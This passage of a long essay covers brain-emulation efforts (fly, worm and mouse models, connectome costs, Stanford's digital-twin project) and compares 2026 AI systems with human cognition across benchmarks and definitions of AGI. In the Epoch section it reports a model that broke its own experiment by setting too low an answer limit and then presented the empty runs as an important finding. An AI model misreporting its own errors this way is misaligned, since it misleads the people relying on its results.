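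Andregg concludes more broadly that the success of such a simple neuron model shows how much of a brain's information lies in its wiring. The shuffling test supports this for taste, but the video of walking is not evidence for it until someone runs the same test on walking.

A newer map would allow a better attempt. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers completed a connectome of one male fly's brain and nerve cord in 2025. A model based on it could carry a signal from the senses to the leg motor neurons through a single animal's wiring, although someone would still have to model the muscles. Eon says it plans to scan a brain and body together.

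### Measured against a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, list seven requirements for a minimal brain emulation. The 2024 fly model meets at most one of them:

| Property | Minimal emulation | Fly model of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Yes, for the brain |
| Neurons | Roughly the whole body's | About 92% of the brain's |
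| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Neurons that excite and neurons that inhibit |
| Neuron model | Several compartments per neuron | A single point |
| Plasticity | Full, including new and lost connections | None |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | The scale of spikes |

Some of these requirements may be stricter than a working copy needs. For example, nobody has shown that a fly's behaviour depends on events lasting a microsecond. The requirement for plasticity is harder to dismiss, because living flies learn and remember. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories, a defect it shares with a human copy whose synapses are frozen. The fly also has far less ability to begin with than the human copy.

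Researchers also need to test what a model does, and they have no agreed way to do so. Zanichelli and colleagues propose four scales: how complex the model's behaviour is, whether that behaviour holds up in situations unlike those used to build the model, how long the model can keep learning, and how much of an individual's character it preserves. They also want to see whether a model responds as the animal does when an experimenter disturbs particular neurons. They rated the main existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

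The Carboncopies Foundation puts more weight on internal activity. It suggests testing whether a copied fly's internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, works as it does in a living fly. It also argues that a model's activity should match the animal's when the animal is doing nothing in particular. The 2024 model would fail that test because its neurons don't fire at rest.

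### Worms that crawl and worms on paper

The worm *C. elegans* defeated earlier attempts at copying, but two models from 2024 have made some progress. Zanichelli and colleagues describe both.

BAAIWorm combines a detailed nervous system with a simulated body of 96 muscles in simulated fluid. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and 14 types of ion channel, and divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The body sends sensory signals back to the neurons, which did not happen in OpenWorm, the best-known earlier worm model. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. When its builders removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, it moved forward poorly.

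They had electrical recordings from only five representative neurons, so they estimated the rest from similar cells. They had no measurements of most synapses and let a computer adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings. The model includes much more biological detail in each neuron than the fly model, but less of that detail was measured. Its only behaviour is zigzagging.

The other approach trains artificial networks on recordings of neurons, without a wiring diagram. Simeon and colleagues used recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, and the predictions worked for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending the predictions from 20 time steps to 180, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is only an extrapolation,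 and the predictions don't include what the worm senses or how it moves. But if predicting two minutes of activity in a 302-neuron animal takes recordings from thousands of individuals, copying a large brain from recordings alone would probably take a very large amount of data.

Pooling data from many worms also makes it unclear which worm the model copies. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody yet knows how much those differences matter.

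### Mouse cortex and a model with 86 billion neurons

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in dense detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. The team also recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive. But the sample is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have corrected the tracing for only a small fraction of its neurons. In a sample of human cortex of about the same size, researchers have fully corrected 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000.

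Simulations can be far larger than maps. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so the run took about ten hours. For much of that time the chips were idle until data arrived from other chips.

The Fudan model has the right number of neurons, but its wiring doesn't match any real person's. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron far too few synapses. The shuffled fly brains show why accurate wiring matters. They had exactly the right number of neurons and the right mix of connection strengths, but in 99 of the 100, the signal from tasting sugar could not reach the neuron that lifts the proboscis.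 A human-sized network with guessed connections is useful for testing computers and studying broad brain rhythms, but it would be surprising if it could think.

### The shortage of data

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data, not computing power, as the main obstacle. Recordings of living neurons are especially scarce, and no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Most are too slow to detect individual spikes, and they last minutes or hours.

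For mammals the gap is much larger. Microscopes can now record about a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second each, or 20 million readings a second in total. Schons estimates that a full recording would need 200 readings a second from every neuron. That is 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, 700 times the present rate, and 17.2 trillion for a person, 860,000 times the present rate. Light also doesn't travel far through brain tissue, and electrodes damage it, so Schons doesn't expect anyone to record a whole mammal's brain neuron by neuron in the near future.

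Mapping doesn't face the same limit, because dead tissue can be scanned slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning in small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it was behaving, then scanned the same brain. Schons says the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Such data could show whether the rules exist, though they might differ between fish and people.

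### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. By Schons's account, 20 electron microscopes would run for five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take 17 years.

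With 70 million neurons, that is $100 to $300 of correction per neuron. Even this looks optimistic, because Schons also says that correcting a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours per neuron, the budget would pay people $2.50 to $7.50 an hour, so the estimate must assume that most neurons take much less time.

The simplest way to scale these figures to a human brain is by volume. A cubic millimetre is 0.2% of a mouse brain, so a whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain of 1.4 litres is 2,800 times larger. Multiplying the correction cost by 2,800 gives $20 trillion to $59 trillion.

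Automation changes this a great deal. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human correction by a factor of about 80. It learned from thousands of verified neurons what a real one looks like, so it can reject joins that would produce an implausible shape. Applying that factor to the 2023 estimate gives:

| | Imaging | Correction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse, by hand | $0.2–0.3 billion | $7–21 billion | $7–21 billion |
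| Mouse, with PATHFINDER | $0.2–0.3 billion | $0.09–0.26 billion | $0.3–0.6 billion |
| Human, by hand | $560–840 billion | $20–59 trillion | $20–60 trillion |
| Human, with PATHFINDER | $560–840 billion | $245–735 billion | $0.8–1.6 trillion |

Once software does most of the correction, imaging becomes a large part of the cost, or even most of it, so cheaper imaging now matters as much as better tracing. Expansion microscopy, the swelling method in Dalrymple's plan, makes electron microscopes unnecessary, and the nonprofit E11 Bio adds protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Schons thinks that with software correction, expansion microscopy and barcodes, a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million. Scaling that cost by brain volume gives $280 billion for a human connectome. Schons instead multiplies by 1,000, which is closer to the ratio of neurons, and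 gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones.

The volume method may overstate the cost of correction, because that cost depends partly on the number of neurons and how they branch. All the figures leave out recordings of living neurons, and most leave out the molecules that determine the strength of each synapse. A map of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) before compression.

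Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons's margins on these dates and costs are very wide, and the human copy could take another 20 to 50 years. The human budget is lower than Schons's estimate for a first human connectome alone, so it depends on prices falling further. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same project, says everyone who focuses specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. This suggests that more money and people could speed up the work, but also that the forecasts are based on very little experience.

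Even then, Schons expects the builders of the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. If this worked, the result would be a generic human mind rather than a copy of a particular person with that person's memories.

### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to model the human brain without mapping its wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported nine days after the announcement that the researchers were still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

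The team will scan each volunteer in two ways. A powerful MRI scanner locates blood flow to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet of magnetic sensors tracks brain activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced.

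Neither scanner can resolve single neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model required to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will have finer detail than either scan, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

There is some precedent in mice. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, an AI model that predicts how neurons respond to kinds of images that were not in its training data. It could also infer some of each neuron's anatomy. The human project is much harder, because a cubic millimetre of human cortex can hold about 16,000 neurons, and very many different firing patterns among them would produce the same blood flow. Behaviour and timing will rule out some of these patterns, but probably far too few to leave only one. Recordings from electrodes implanted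 in some patients could test the hypothesis in a few places. Zanichelli and colleagues think that non-invasive scans lack the detail that emulation needs.

Not all of the project's aims depend on emulation. Daniel Yamins, one of its researchers, told Chan that he wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A model could help with that without containing realistic neurons, much as a weather model can be useful without tracking molecules. But predicting the effects of interventions will be a hard test, because a model that has only learned which patterns occur together may be wrong about what happens when a doctor changes one of them.

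Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will explain anything. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Neuralink and others have released or begun similar models this year, and that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. In a published exchange, Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debate whether predicting a brain's activity helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Prediction might be enough for someone who only wants a copy. But the term "digital twin" suggests a copy of a particular person, whereas a model trained on about 140 hours of data from each of 100 people would simulate human brains in general.

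### What the fly shows about claim B

The fly model is the best evidence so far against the strong form of claim B, that people must understand what a brain's circuits compute before they can copy them. Shiu and colleagues built the model from a map, a sign for each neuron and one rule, without specifying how a fly decides to eat, and it carried a signal from taste to movement through the right neurons. They then used the model to understand some of the circuits. One group of touch neurons failed to activate the grooming neuron it connects to, but when the team silenced three inhibitory cells in the model, the signal got through. That gave them an explanation to test in living flies.

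The evidence covers only a few circuits, though, and the team already knew which neurons detect sugar, which one lifts the proboscis, and, from years of experiments, what results the model should give. Without those experiments, they could not have known that the model was wrong about Usnea, or thought to look for a missing neuropeptide. This is Steven Byrnes's problem of noticing what a model has left out, and here the team needed only a good description of the flies' behaviour to notice the gap.

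Building these copies has required some understanding of the brain's components. The fly model did well with a crude account of its neurons, but it failed where inhibition at rest or slow chemistry mattered, and it is expected to do badly in other circuits that depend on them. The worm model had a much richer account of each neuron, but its builders had to guess most of the values.

A stricter test is feasible for insects. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and check whether a copy avoids the same smell and can learn to avoid another. If the copy passed, and researchers had built it by measuring the parts without first working out how the fly's memory circuits work, the strong form of claim B would be false for flies. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and researchers know much less about what most of its circuits should do.

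## How engineered AI compares with human general cognition, 2023 to 2026

Until a few years ago, the case for claim C, that engineers can produce general intelligence without copying a brain, rested mostly on analogy. Language models are now good enough to compare with people on demanding work. The comparison has to cover each ability separately, as it does for birds and aeroplanes, because a machine can be far ahead of people on one dimension of thinking and far behind on another, as Armer said in 1960. Most of the systems below are agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it write and run programs, look things up and work through many steps without human help.

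### Mathematics and physics

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

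MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the search towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but doesn't show what the AI would have done alone. It also explains very little so far. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, they may learn more from it than from the AI-assisted proof.

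*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI working alone on 50 unpublished problems that physicists contributed from current research. The answers were hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. One problem was to take a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and find a similar result in four. Solving it meant finding the calculation, adapting its equations and writing a program to solve them, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

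OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web access, it still solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so it seems to have memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known techniques to a new case. The test measures calculation, which comes after a researcher has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it.

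*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest model got more than 95% right, but the models' written reasoning did not always support their answers.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than these professionals.

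METR's standard method assumes that a model's odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(h/t)

Here b measures how quickly success falls off, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), h is under 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

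The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

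Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that they do and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

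Results from real work are much less impressive. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers delegate, with nobody stepping in. Putting those figures into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
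| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The length of task that agents finish 80% of the time has also barely changed, though this estimate extrapolates from two data points, both for much longer tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. He estimates that benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those figures would then be about 12 and 9 minutes.

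Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad guide to what someone can safely delegate. But AI's weakness doesn't explain the whole gap. Real research includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, and OpenAI's figures don't include a success rate for people given the same instructions. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If researchers began delegating harder ones, the agents improved more than the table shows.

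### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks suit AI partly because a computer can score them. Its latest tests also include some that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

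The research group Epoch AI gave AI models its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in October the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

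In November Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Models did worst when they had to decide what was worth doing. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

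A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail every task, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 95% per requirement, it would succeed 60% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that models could go quite suddenly from failing most such tasks to passing most of them. Epoch has already seen this once, with a simple chart-making task that Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

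People who use agents in research describe the same weakness. Chandra and colleagues, speaking from experience rather than measurement, say that agents rarely switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and that the problems they propose dwell on details physicists find dull. OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' judgement, but The Rundown AI reports a change between two models released only months apart. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, whereas OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

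### Learning, energy and physical skill

A new employee at Epoch would also do some of these tasks badly in the first week, but would then get better. A released model's weights usually stay fixed until its developer trains a new version, so the model is like the frozen copy of an adult, which had to rely on a diary.

The diary works better for a model than for a person. Someone who wrote 2,000 words of notes on each of 250 working days would have 500,000 words after a year. A person would need more than a day to reread them, but some models can take in that much at once. Notes are a good way to keep facts, decisions and instructions, but not skills, and the cluttered chart suggests that a model can have examples available without having learned from them.

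Learning from little data is a closely related problem. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on roughly a thousand times as many words as a person hears growing up. Today's leading models train on far more, and they surpass most people in mathematics despite needing so much data. That need may matter more for judgement, where practice is scarce. A scientist might finish only twenty projects in a decade, and a method that needs thousands of graded attempts can't learn much from twenty.

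The physics test allows a rough comparison of energy use. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and OpenAI charges at least what its electricity costs, the $2.33 price per problem pays for at most 23 kilowatt-hours. That is about 145 times the 0.16 kilowatt-hours a 20-watt brain uses in an eight-hour day. The true ratio is probably far lower, because most of the price goes on chips, buildings, staff and profit. However, the estimate also leaves out the energy used to train the model. Using more energy than their natural counterparts hasn't made either aeroplanes or the model uneconomic.

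None of these tests involves a body. A system with perfect scores on all of them could still fail Wozniak's coffee test, and it couldn't do the job of Brooks's care robot. Physical skill is also harder to train. The web holds vast amounts of text but few records of what a hand feels as it grips a cup, and a robot can't practise in a real kitchen at a thousand times normal speed. A brain copy would already have a lifetime's experience of movement, but it too would need a suitable body.

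| Ability | Recent AI result | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with an expert's guidance | AI and expert together |
| Calculations in physics | 49 of 50 research problems (Chandra and colleagues) | AI on breadth and cost; about level with world experts in their own fields |
| Software tasks with checkable answers | Half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours (Kinniment and colleagues) | AI usually matches or beats skilled testers |
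| A research group's regular work | 82% of requirements, no task passed (Hong) | People |
| Designing useful tests of AI | None useful (Newsroom America) | People |
| Learning a job over months | Mostly limited to notes | People |
| Energy for a day's expert calculation | At most 23 kWh, against 0.16 kWh for a brain | People |

### Two scored definitions of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition turns a profile like this into a number, with up to ten points for each of their ten abilities. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

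| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, and the models of late 2026 would surely score higher than GPT-5. But a model that still couldn't store new memories could score at most 90, like the frozen copy. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a long input or a searchable file as a substitute for that ability. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to the score.

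A simple average treats a missing ability as the loss of ten points, however much other work depends on it. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article cites a method that penalises uneven profiles and cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. If GPT-5 earned a single point for storing memories, its geometric mean would rise to 49%, but its ordinary average would rise only to 58%. No formula can settle how much one serious gap should count, so somebody has to decide that before choosing one.

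Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) uses grades instead of a total score. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in that grade. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults. Current models are well past that level in calculation and in programming tasks with checkable answers, but they seem to fall short of it in designing a useful test or planning an experiment.

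Whether current models are competent at *most* tasks therefore depends on the list of tasks used. AI would do much better on a list of tasks that computers can score than on one weighted by the hours people spend at work. The scheme also counts learning new skills as a task, and current models do this well within one session but poorly over months.

| Definition | Do the leading models of late 2026 meet it? |
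| --- | --- |
| Median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Probably, at least for tasks done on a computer |
| Median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, including learning (Morris and colleagues) | Unclear, and no if learning over months is essential |
| Well-educated adult in all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No |

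### Has AGI arrived?

The best argument that AI has reached general intelligence is that people should judge machines as they judge each other. A randomly chosen adult would fail nearly all of Epoch's tasks, couldn't start on the physics problems and would probably design a useless test of AI, yet nobody concludes that this person lacks general intelligence. Most people have serious gaps in their abilities, so by the same standard such gaps shouldn't disqualify a model. A model that can draft a contract, find a software fault and help prove a famous theorem also covers a wider range than any individual.

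Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, comes close to this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". He had asked it to start a profitable business, hack some hardware and do original academic research, among other things.

The best reply is that the random adult could learn. After a few years of training, many adults could do Epoch's work, and they would keep improving on the job. The frozen copy of an adult fell short of AGI in the full sense because it couldn't learn, and a model with fixed weights should face the same test. The model starts with far more knowledge than the frozen adult and makes better use of its notes, so it can do much more work, but releasing a new version every few months doesn't train it for a particular employer's job.

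This reply seems stronger, but only against the claim that AGI has arrived in the full sense. It doesn't show that current models fall below the median person at most intellectual tasks, and someone who uses AGI to mean only at least matching the median person at those tasks can reasonably say it is here. OpenAI's claims about research are more modest. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report, says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

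Some would draw the line at mathematics, since few people expected a machine to help settle the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams suggests that the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results from Epoch and METR fit this better than the idea that one general ability has risen evenly. They also fit Hayes and Ford's expectation that AI would be superb at some things and inept at others.

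### More engineering, or lessons from the brain?

One explanation for AI's uneven profile is how it is trained, rather than how it differs from a brain. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. On this account, AI is weak at judgement because nobody has found a good way to reward good judgement, and better training would fix this. The same kind of network is excellent at proofs and poor at designing tests, so a lack of spikes, glia or dendrites can't be a general barrier to difficult thought.

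Supporters of NeuroAI could answer that people acquire judgement from a few slow, ambiguous results, without an automatic marker, so perhaps the brain has a way of learning that engineers lack. Epoch's results give this some support, since its models were weak at picking up patterns even from plenty of examples. The brain's ability to learn over months is an even better candidate for what engineers lack. When they keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. Many neuroscientists think the brain reduces this problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and building them into the cortex slowly.

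Recent progress favours engineering, but not decisively. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's Fable line went from 65% to 82% in about a month, with no sign that a discovery about brains was responsible. OpenAI's Astra line stayed at 65%. AI is also helping to build its successors. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of AI assistance. However, METR could not run a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to less clearly defined ones.

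Several experiments could help to tell the two explanations apart:

- **Give judgement a training signal.** Experts could score thousands of proposed tests or experiments, and engineers could train a model on the scores. If different experts then found its new proposals useful, the main thing missing was feedback. If the model had only learned to please the original judges, the problem would go deeper.
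- **Ration the examples.** Researchers could give people and models the same ten or twenty examples of an unfamiliar style or line of work and compare what each produces. If larger models closed the gap, no new learning method would be necessary. A gap that stayed the same as models grew would be evidence that one is.
- **Follow a new job for six months.** A new employee and a model could start with the same instructions and get the same corrections. The important measure is how each one's error rate changes, not who does better on the first day. If the model improved for a week and then stopped, while the employee kept improving, notes would not be enough.
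- **Compare remedies.** Engineers could then try nightly retraining on the model's own work, a memory system based on the hippocampus, and other methods, with the same budget for each.

Only the last experiment could show that engineers should borrow the brain's solution. The others could show that a new method of learning is necessary, but Kokotajlo's test also depends on whether engineers could find one without the brain's help. If the memory system based on the hippocampus clearly performed best, Zador and colleagues would have a strong case for more neuroscience in AI. Claim C would still hold, because a machine that borrowed one principle of memory would not be a copy of a brain, just as the Wrights' machine was not a copy of a buzzard.
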